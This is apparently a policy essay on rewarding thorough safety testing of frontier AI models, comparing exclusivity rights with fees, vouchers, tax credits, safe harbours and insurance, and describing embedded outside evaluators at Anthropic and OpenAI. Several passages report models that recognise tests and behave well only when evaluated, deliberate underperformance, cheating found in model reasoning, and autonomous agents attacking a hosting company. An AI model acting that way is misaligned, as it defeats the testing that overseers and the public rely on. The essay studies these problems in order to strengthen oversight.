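Suppose a model has a serious flaw with probability h. The developer chooses a testing effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its tests find the flaw if there is one. If the tests find it, the model fails and stays off the market. If they miss it, the model goes on sale and the flaw later costs the developer L in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Testing costs c(e), and R is all the developer's earnings that depend on the model passing, including ordinary sales and any exclusivity.

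The model passes unless it has a flaw and the tests find it, so the chance of passing is 1 − he. The chance that a flaw slips through is h(1 − e). The developer's expected payoff is therefore

R(1 − he) − hL(1 − e) − c(e)

More effort makes the developer less likely to lose L but more likely to lose R. It does best to add effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

c′(e) = h(L − R)

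Here c′(e) is the rate at which the cost of testing rises with effort. Effort therefore rises with L and falls with R. Once R is as large as L, the developer does best to look for flaws only as much as the law can force it to.

For example, let h be 0.1, L be $500 million and the cost of testing be $20 million × e². Then c′(e) is $40 million × e, and the best level of effort is (500 − R) ÷ 400, capped at 1, with R in millions of dollars.

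| R, gained only by passing ($ million) | Effort | Spending on tests ($ million) | Chance of selling a flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 0% |
| 300 | 0.5 | 5 | 5% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 7.5% |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The first row is only a reference point, since a developer with nothing to gain from passing wouldn't build the model. In the lower rows, effort falls by half when exclusivity adds $100 million to ordinary sales worth $300 million. In the earlier example, complete protection from copying raised a model's lifetime income by 14 percent. Even that would raise R from $300 million to $343 million and reduce effort from 0.5 to about 0.39.

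The result is this stark because finding a flaw is assumed to cost the developer all of R. Often the developer can repair the model and try again, so it loses only the cost of the repair and the delay. This smaller sum then replaces R in the condition for the best effort. If a repair takes six weeks and the delay costs 13 percent of the model's income, a developer with $500 million at stake loses $65 million by finding the flaw, ignoring the cost of the repair, and still makes full effort. A larger prize does little harm here, because the developer can collect most of it later.

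It does much more harm if the delay makes the developer lose the exclusivity. Suppose $300 million of the $500 million comes from exclusivity that goes only to the first developer to pass, and a six-week repair would put the developer in second place. The developer would then lose the $300 million and 13 percent of its $200 million in ordinary income, or $326 million in all, and its effort would fall to about 0.44.

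Developers also don't always behave as the formula predicts. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, although no rule required it to. The company may have expected a bad release to do it serious harm, or its staff may have cared about the result for other reasons. The formula shows which way a prize pushes developers, but other motives can be stronger.

### Paying for evidence whatever it shows

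The incentive changes if the developer earns exclusivity for thorough testing rather than for a good result. The developer with $300 million in ordinary sales chooses an effort of 0.5 and expects a payoff of $255 million. With full effort it would expect $250 million, because it would spend more on tests and find more reasons not to sell. A payment of just over $5 million for full effort, whatever the tests found, would therefore be enough to make it choose full effort.

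If the government instead granted a right worth $100 million on those terms, it would also get full effort, but about $95 million of the payment would be rent. Granting the same right for passing would cut effort to 0.25. Paying for evidence avoids this loss of effort, but a regulator that doesn't know the developer's costs can't tell how much payment is enough, and a period of exclusivity is a clumsy way to deliver $5 million.

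A firm that tests a drug in children gets six months of paediatric exclusivity even if the drug fails in them. The extra months are still worth something because the drug is on sale to adults. A frontier model that fails its tests is not on sale, so an exclusive right over it would be worthless. The right would have to apply to a repaired version or to another of the developer's models. If it applied to another model, its value would depend on how well that model sold, which has nothing to do with the tests.

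### When the regulator has to be persuaded

In the model above, a developer that doesn't look for flaws still passes. Drug regulators instead put the burden of proof on the developer, and this changes the effect of a reward. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) describes a firm that pays for research to persuade a regulator. Each result makes the regulator more or less confident that the product is good. The firm gains a fixed benefit from approval whether the product is good or bad, so it values information only for persuading the regulator.

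The firm keeps doing research as long as the regulator's confidence in the product stays between two thresholds. The regulator approves the product at the upper threshold, and the firm gives up at the lower one because approval has become too unlikely to justify the cost of more research. Suppose another round of tests costs $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of winning approval. If the firm would give up after a failed round, it pays for the tests only if approval is worth more than $200 million. A larger reward can therefore lead to more research here, because the firm gets nothing until it has produced the evidence.

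Henry and Ottaviani find that the firm always gives up too early from the point of view of the regulator, which benefits from the research but doesn't pay for it. A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance should therefore set it lower than it otherwise would, to keep the firm from giving up. Both sides are then better off than if the regulator could keep asking for more. This suggests that exclusivity could replace some of this leniency, because firms would put up with a higher standard if approval were worth more. This is the best theoretical argument that compensation would let a regulator demand more thorough tests.

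However, the firm stops testing as soon as it reaches the upper threshold, so a larger reward produces no evidence beyond what the regulator demands. It only makes the firm persist longer with products that have had bad results. This is sometimes wasteful, and Henry and Ottaviani show that a regulator who counts the cost of research may want a stricter standard to discourage firms from testing unpromising drugs for too long.

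The theory also assumes that everyone sees the results. Henry and Ottaviani's earlier draft of *Research and the Approval Process* (2014) also covered firms that withhold information. A developer that can run a test ten times and report only the best run can be persuasive without doing better research. Exclusivity would then increase its gain from hiding the other nine. So whether a reward improves testing depends heavily on what the regulator can observe.

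### Why the quality of a test is hard to see

AI evaluators have no settled equivalent of a clinical trial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. It describes the first as the peak of current practice, recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and considers the third and fourth not yet feasible. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it in some important way. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such audits, so they have an interest in more auditing, but that gives them no obvious reason to understate what auditors can already do.

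A test can look thorough and still miss a danger because the testers had too little access to the model. With black-box access, they can only give the model tasks and read its output. With white-box access, they can also examine its internal workings and train it further, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questions don't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often got only black-box access, little technical information and days rather than weeks. Two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

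More time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat tests that went wrong, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it can interfere with a developer's release schedule. This lends some support to compensation. If a developer held back a finished model for 20 working days while its competitors carried on, it would lose about 9 percent of the model's income, assuming as before that a model keeps 30 percent of its earning power from one year to the next. The developer could avoid part of that loss by giving evaluators access before the model was finished.

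Evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. But METR's confidence in the results also depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

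Models that recognise a test make matters worse, because a developer can run every test properly and still get the wrong answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed how a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. In the effort model, suppose a flawed AI system behaves well in half of the tests that would otherwise have exposed it. Full effort then finds only half of the flaws, so a regulator that rewards full effort gets only half the intended protection.

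Weak tests also give developers less reason to run them. With R at $300 million, the developer's best level of effort would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and its tests would catch a flaw only one time in eight. The chance of selling a flawed model would rise from 5 percent to almost 9 percent. In this example, better methods would improve safety because each test would find more and developers would choose to do more testing.

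Some dangers also arise before there is a finished model to test. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack. The problem had arisen much earlier in development. A company's monitoring and response to warnings also matter, and tests of the model alone cannot measure them. If exclusivity depended only on tests before release, companies would put more effort into the last stage of development and perhaps less into the earlier ones.

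### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 the two companies began to give outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms quoted in a Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

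METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows how much such terms matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The work began in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain why the redaction terms were broader.

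Anthropic described the redactions as protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. A company with less to fear from competitors could publish more, but exclusivity would remove its reason for secrecy only if the right were much broader than one against copying, such as a ban on similar models. A right against copying would not stop competitors from using what they had read to build their own models.

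Redactions don't always remove important information. METR also examined internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four companies redacted anything important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

Even evaluators with good access to a model may not be able to settle whether it meets a standard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a valuable exclusive right had depended on that threshold, a legal dispute over whether the models had crossed it could have continued after they were outdated.

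OpenAI chose four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and announced their work on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A reward for thorough testing would need something close to Transluce's review, because somebody has to judge the developer's tests as well as the model.

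In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors' access is very narrow. She says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

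*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms for publication. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how these limits affect what it can conclude.

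That last right would be useful in a reward scheme, because a regulator could refuse exclusivity whenever evaluators reported that the developer had withheld something they needed. The regulator would also have to see the evidence withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing unredacted reports with company boards and, in some cases, with regulators.

These arrangements are voluntary and give neither company a protected period, which shows that developers will sometimes accept outside scrutiny without one. They also developed under conditions where a critical report causes a company some embarrassment. If the same report could shorten its exclusivity by months, the company would have much more reason to argue over scope, redactions and the choice of evaluator.

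### How developers could game the right

No country has tried this kind of exclusivity for AI, so predictions of how developers would game it have to rest on their incentives and on what drug companies have done. The easiest way would be to restart the exclusivity period with a new version number, much as drug companies prolong a drug's protection by making small changes, a practice called evergreening. A developer that received six months of exclusivity for every new model and released one every four months would always be protected.

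Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators lighter access when a developer makes a minor update and deeper access when a model's abilities jump. A law could use the same distinction to decide which updates qualify for a new exclusivity period, provided the regulator judged them by measured abilities and not by the developer's label. But developers could then hold back improvements until together they counted as a jump. A simpler safeguard would be to set one end date for each family of models, including later versions. The developer would still have to test those versions but would get no extra exclusivity for them.

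Splitting one product into several filings would have a similar effect. A developer might seek one period for a model's coding abilities, another for its voice and a third for its control of a computer. Splitting could also make the tests worse, because some dangers come from a combination of abilities. A model that can find a security flaw is more dangerous if it can also exploit the flaw by itself. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system from one part of it. The safeguard is to require a single filing per underlying model, covering everything the developer sells with it, and to let all the protection expire on the same day.

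Developers would have little reason to prolong testing of a finished model. The $10 billion model in the earlier example lost about $30 million for each day of delay, and even a complete ban on rival models had to last more than four days to make up for each day lost. A developer would gain more by calling a half-trained model ready and finishing it while the compensated days accumulated.

As in drug law, the time counted toward exclusivity should not start until the application is complete. For AI, the count could start when the developer submits the version it intends to sell, and stop whenever the developer changes the model or fails to answer a question. Enforcement of the diligence rule for drugs depends on outside complaints. To avoid this for AI, the regulator should record the time itself.

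A race to file first would be more dangerous, since it gives developers a reason to overlook flaws, as the calculation above shows. A law can guard against this by giving every developer that meets the standard the same right, starting when it releases its own model, and by letting a developer that stops to repair a flaw keep the whole period. A right against copying can work this way, because several companies can hold one at the same time. A ban on competing models would still create the race, since its value comes from keeping other companies out.

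The large developers would probably also have a strong influence on the rules, since they know the most about the tests and have already begun to propose terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The delay is sensible when a finding could help attackers, but a company could also use it to soften bad news. If testing earned exclusivity, the same companies would gain from standards that suited their own methods and were expensive for smaller competitors to meet.

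To limit this, the regulator could consult smaller developers and outside researchers before choosing the tests, publish its reasons, and review the list on a fixed schedule. It should accept any method that works at least as well as the listed one. It would also have to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. They also want an independent body to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A regulator could go further and choose each developer's evaluator.

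These safeguards would make the system slower and more complicated. Officials would have to decide when a model was complete, which products belonged together and whether an improvement was large enough, and developers could challenge each decision. At the rate of decline described earlier, a model would lose 45 percent of its earning power during a six-month dispute.

### Where a reward could still help

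The case for exclusivity is stronger when the evidence would benefit many people but one company would have to pay for it. Suppose a study of how to tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested would cost $60 million and be worth $25 million to each of four developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would pay for the study alone. A reward of just over $35 million would persuade one of them to run it. The public might gain more than the developers, since regulators could use the method on every later model.

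A reward for verified evidence could also help when most of the harm from a flaw would fall on outsiders. If a missed flaw would cost the developer only $50 million in the earlier model, its effort would be 0.125 if it gained nothing by passing, and zero if passing were worth $50 million or more. Such a developer has little reason to look for the flaw, however much it might harm others. The reward would add a reason to look, but payment for passing would not.

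A regulator might also want tests that it has no power to require, such as a long study of a model already on sale. The best argument for paediatric exclusivity was that regulators wanted studies they could not require. A model on sale is already earning money, so a longer protected period would be worth something even if the study turned out badly.

In each of these cases the regulator should specify the study before the developer begins, pay regardless of the result, and require the developer to share the methods and findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a useful way to specify the work, in which the developer makes definite claims about safety and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. An evaluator could check a claim such as "the monitor covers every internal use of this model." If the reward depended on how well the evaluators had checked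 the claim, rather than on whether it was true, the developer would have less reason to choose only claims it was sure would pass.

As with drugs, the size of the reward would depend on sales, not on the value of the study. A small company with a better idea for a test might have no product that would benefit from exclusivity.

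## Other ways to offset the cost of testing

Instead of granting exclusivity, a government could offset the cost of testing by shortening the wait before release, paying for the tests, or reducing developers' legal risks. It could also make unsafe releases more expensive, which would give developers their own reason to test. These options differ in who pays, whether they reward thorough testing or only a pass, and how much economic rent they create.

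### Faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, originally 12 months for a standard drug and later 10 months. The fees paid for more reviewers, and the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

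Fees could reduce an AI developer's main loss by paying for faster reviews. For the $10 billion model described earlier, cutting a review from 90 days to 30 would save more than $1.6 billion if competitors were not waiting too, so even a $50 million fee would be a bargain. The developer would receive little or no rent, because it would be paying for the service and regaining only time it would otherwise have lost to review.

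Deadlines risk making reviewers rush. The FDA stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in month six, when the deadline fell, as in month four, and then dropped nearly twelvefold by month eight.

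Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the agency's records had gaps too. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most prominent warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

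The 2012 study covered a longer period and reached a similar result. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a new warning of this kind and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials under time pressure neglect the final work on labels and risk management plans. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that this analysis also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Both sides had a reputation to defend, since Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA.

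Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at informal deadlines instead. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and the drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The December surges account for about 20 percent of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8 percent for the month if approvals were spread evenly. A holiday doesn't make a drug riskier, but reviewers may choose which drugs to push through before one. Together, these studies make it plausible that haste does harm, but how much is uncertain. They also don't show that deadlines are harmful overall, since patients benefit from getting good drugs sooner.

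An AI regulator could reduce the pressure on testers to meet deadlines by keeping its fees even when it missed one, and by letting testers pause the deadline, with written reasons, when a result needed explaining. The law would also have to specify what happens if the deadline passes before testing is finished. If developers could then start selling, as drug companies could under the 1938 law, models would go on sale with unfinished tests whenever testers fell behind.

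Regulators can also shorten the tests themselves, as they did for blood cancers, but AI testing has no comparably proven shortcut.

Under staged release, a developer sells to a limited group of customers while testing continues. The 2026 executive order already provides for trusted partners to receive a model before the public. If these customers brought in 40 percent of the usual income during a six-week wait, the developer's loss would fall from 13 percent of the model's lifetime income to about 8 percent. Staged release works best against dangers that grow with the number of users, such as misuse by strangers. It gives less protection if the model itself might act dangerously.

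### Vouchers for a faster review

A priority review voucher entitles its holder to an FDA decision up to four months sooner. A company can earn one by developing a treatment for a rare childhood disease, for example, and may use it for a different drug or sell it. The voucher does not improve a drug's chance of approval, and the company that uses it pays an extra fee (이, 2026, *우선심사 바우처*).

Vouchers are expensive. Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $195 million, according to RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*. The FDA granted another to Egetis Therapeutics in September 2026 after approving the drug Emcitate, and Egetis then agreed to sell it for $190 million. A buyer whose drug makes $570 million a year in profit would earn back the $190 million in four months.

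Unlike exclusivity, a voucher is worth about as much to a small company as to a large one, because its price doesn't depend on sales of the drug that earned it. But a company gets the voucher only if its drug is approved, so the voucher rewards passing the tests. The voucher's price also doesn't depend on the cost of the research, so a company that developed its drug cheaply, or would have developed it anyway, receives a large windfall.

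Evidence that vouchers lead to more research is thin. Everson (2026), in *A rare opportunity*, reports that investment in companies working on rare diseases has risen since the government renewed the scheme. Investors may have had other reasons, and more investment doesn't necessarily produce more drugs.

A separate voucher scheme run by the FDA's commissioner has done worse. The agency put it on hold in November 2026, and *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts had consistently questioned how it awarded the vouchers. An AI scheme that let officials choose who received faster treatment would invite the same suspicion, especially as critics already accuse the White House of treating developers unpredictably.

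An AI regulator could offer a fast-track pass to anyone who completed a specified safety study, whatever the study found. A small testing company with no model of its own could earn the pass and sell it to a developer. But the reward could be far too large. Cutting a review from 30 days to 14 would be worth about $490 million to the developer of the $10 billion model, many times the $60 million cost of the study discussed earlier. The regulator could limit the excess by auctioning the pass and paying for the study out of the proceeds.

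A pass would also be riskier for AI than for drugs. Drug companies finish their main trials before the FDA's review begins, so a faster review doesn't shorten the trials. For a frontier model, the review may include the testing itself, and outside evaluators already complain that they get days rather than weeks to test. A pass should therefore move a model up the queue without shortening its tests. Even then, competitors might wait longer, so the buyer would partly be paying for a lead over them. A pass would be worth little under current American law, because developers don't have to wait for approval.

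### Public money

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a tax credit for AI safety research, modelled on the credit for trials of rare-disease drugs. Arbel argues that large developers have enough money but spend too little of it on safety. OpenAI, for example, promised one safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time, but by Arbel's account gave the team only 1 to 2 percent.

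A tax credit pays for testing regardless of what the tests find. In the effort model described earlier, a credit for half the cost of testing would move the developer with $300 million at stake from half effort to full effort. It would cost taxpayers $10 million, about twice the smallest payment that would have had the same effect. But if the developer had as much to lose by finding a flaw as by missing it, it would have no reason to look for one even if testing were free.

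The tax authority would also have to distinguish safety research from work that simply makes a model more capable. Arbel acknowledges that this is difficult, since scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, but thinks it would be irrational for developers to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies. However, developers could claim the credit for research they had already planned, without any elaborate scheme.

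Arbel also suggests a tax credit for customers who choose certified systems, perhaps 10 percent of the price. This would encourage foreign developers to seek certification too, much as American energy-efficiency credits led foreign manufacturers to redesign their appliances. But the subsidy would reward passing the tests and grow with sales, regardless of what the tests cost. For a model with $10 billion in sales, a 10 percent credit would cost taxpayers $1 billion.

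A government can also pay for particular studies. A grant pays in advance, which suits research with an uncertain outcome. A prize pays only for success, so judges must be able to check whether the goal has been met. One such goal is a method that reliably detects when a model recognises a test. The government could also employ the testers itself, as Castro prefers. Developers would then have no say in who tested their models and would earn no rent from the results.

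None of this makes up for lost sales. Compensating the developer in the earlier example for a six-week delay to one model would cost $1.3 billion, and a legislature would probably hesitate to spend that much on a large company. Exclusivity could cost the public just as much, but the cost would appear in customers' bills instead of the government's budget.

Public recognition is much cheaper. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety methods or tools. Arbel points to a federal programme that recognises safe workplaces. Its members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but this may be weak evidence that recognition improves safety, because workplaces that were already safe had the best chance of joining.

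Durvasula and Ouellette favour more public spending on drug research, including federal infrastructure for clinical trials, but they would keep exclusivity. Exclusivity gives firms a strong incentive to succeed, and because the reward depends on later sales, officials don't have to estimate in advance what a drug will be worth. They add that public research institutions also have many failures, and that bills to replace drug patents with prizes have made no progress in Congress.

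The first two reasons don't apply well to safety evidence. Drug sales are a rough guide to a drug's value, though Durvasula and Ouellette acknowledge that insurance distorts them. A test that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon mostly protects people who never bought the model, so the test's value hardly affects the model's price. Officials would still have to judge the quality of the tests, and rewarding success would give developers an incentive to pass them. The political argument applies better, because exclusivity needs no public money.

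Customers sometimes pay for their own safety. If a bank chooses a model because it is less likely to leak clients' data, the developer profits from better testing without exclusivity. But Arbel recalls that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from its safety campaign.

### Protection from lawsuits and state laws

A liability safe harbour, such as Ball's plan for certified developers, protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets set conditions. It costs the government almost nothing, but people harmed by the company's model may go uncompensated. The protection is also worth most to the developer that expects the most claims, which may well be the one with the most dangerous model.

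A safe harbour can also weaken the incentive to test. In the effort model, suppose it cut what a missed flaw costs the developer from $500 million to $250 million. The developer with $300 million at stake would then stop looking for flaws unless certification required it to. A milder rule would let a court treat certified testing as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. The developer should also lose the protection if it withheld a bad result.

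Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, would spare developers from following different rules in different states. According to Stan, the Senate negotiators' draft combined it with the new federal power to block unsafe models. Senator Amy Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

Pre-emption of state laws, like the Hatch-Waxman Act, would be a bargain with a whole industry. Developers would accept federal control in return for a single set of rules, and residents of states with stronger laws would lose some protection. Once Congress had pre-empted those laws, a developer would gain nothing more from pre-emption by testing more thoroughly. The bargain could therefore help a testing law pass, but the quality of the tests would depend on what the law required.

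### Competition, liability and insurance

A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model has reasons to care about safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies using a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer doesn't bear this harm directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

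The developer first decides how much safety training to do and negotiates its fees. Each business then decides how much training to add, and finally they compete for customers. A business's cost per unit of output is

a + b ÷ N^β, with N = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how expensive accidents are. N is the effective amount of safety training, which combines the business's own training, k, with the developer's, n. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is less than one because the developer's general training is less useful for a particular business's task. If β is 0.5, four times as much effective training halves the cost of accidents.

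Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer model lowers a business's costs and helps it take customers from the others, but the industry as a whole doesn't benefit from that shift. Tsoy's formulas put effective training about 76 percent above the industry's most profitable level when there are five businesses with moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), β is 0.5 and the developer does little training itself. Effective training is then still slightly below the best level for the industry and its customers combined, counting customers' gains from lower prices but not any harm that accidents do to them.

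However, more competition also reduces profits, so each business has less to gain from improving its model, and total investment in safety can fall. The developer may also invest too little, because it captures only part of the benefit its customers get from a safer model. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy, partly financed by a tax on the companies that benefit, could help. A compulsory minimum standard would also raise investment, but one that was too strict could drive the developer out of the market.

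One result gives exclusivity some support. In the model, a developer with more bargaining power invests at least as much in safety as one with less, and exclusivity could increase that power by leaving customers with fewer alternatives. But the main model has only one developer, so it leaves out what customers would lose if exclusivity kept a competitor out. It also assumes that audits work perfectly and excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for compulsory pre-deployment testing. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who were not customers, so the businesses that buy the AI system have much less reason to pay for preventing it.

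Liability can make the developer pay for such harm, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. If the law required it to buy $200 billion of insurance, the premium would be at least $200 million a year to cover expected claims. A safeguard that halved the risk could then save the company about $100 million a year, if tests convinced the insurer that it worked.

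Insurers can also require particular tests, monitor a company or refuse to cover it. But insurance creates moral hazard: a company takes less care because someone else will pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers made their customers safer and others in which they failed to. Some insurers underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Because a bad test result may raise a developer's premium, insurance can give the developer a reason to hide it, as a prize for passing can.

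Trout thinks insurance could still do much to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but only with a carefully designed mandate. The mandate would apply to a few major developers, which would preferably buy cover from a specialised insurer that they owned together. It would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary. Joint owners would have a reason to watch one another, since each would share the cost of another's accident. However, nobody has much experience of pricing such risks. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

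Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a related idea, regulatory markets, in which the government licenses private regulators and developers choose among them. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would work similarly. Developers would pay for the checks, and competition could keep fees down, but it could also reward the most lenient regulator. Unlike an insurer, which has to pay claims when it misjudges a risk, a private regulator may lose only its reputation or licence.

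The table compares these instruments with exclusivity. The rents are rough judgements and would depend on the details of each law.

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | What the developer must do to benefit | Likely rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster review paid for by fees | Developers | Submit a model and pay the fee | Very small |
| Staged release | People exposed to early misuse | Limit who can use the model | Small |
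| Fast-track pass | Competitors that wait longer | Complete a specified study or buy a pass | Large, unless the regulator auctions passes |
| Tax credit for testing | Taxpayers | Spend money on tests | Moderate, as some tests would happen anyway |
| Grants and public testing | Taxpayers | Carry out agreed research or submit to tests | Small |
| Prize | Taxpayers | Achieve a result that judges can check | Depends on the size of the prize |
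| Liability safe harbour | People harmed by the model | Obtain certification | Largest for the riskiest developers |
| Pre-emption of state law | Residents of states with stronger laws | Follow the federal rules | Large if the federal rules are weak |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers | Convince the insurer that the risk is low | Small, unless the insurer overcharges |
| Licensed private regulators | Developers | Satisfy the regulator they choose | Small, unless checks are lenient |
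| Exclusivity | Customers and competitors | Pass the tests or complete a specified study | Potentially very large, and greater for best-selling models |
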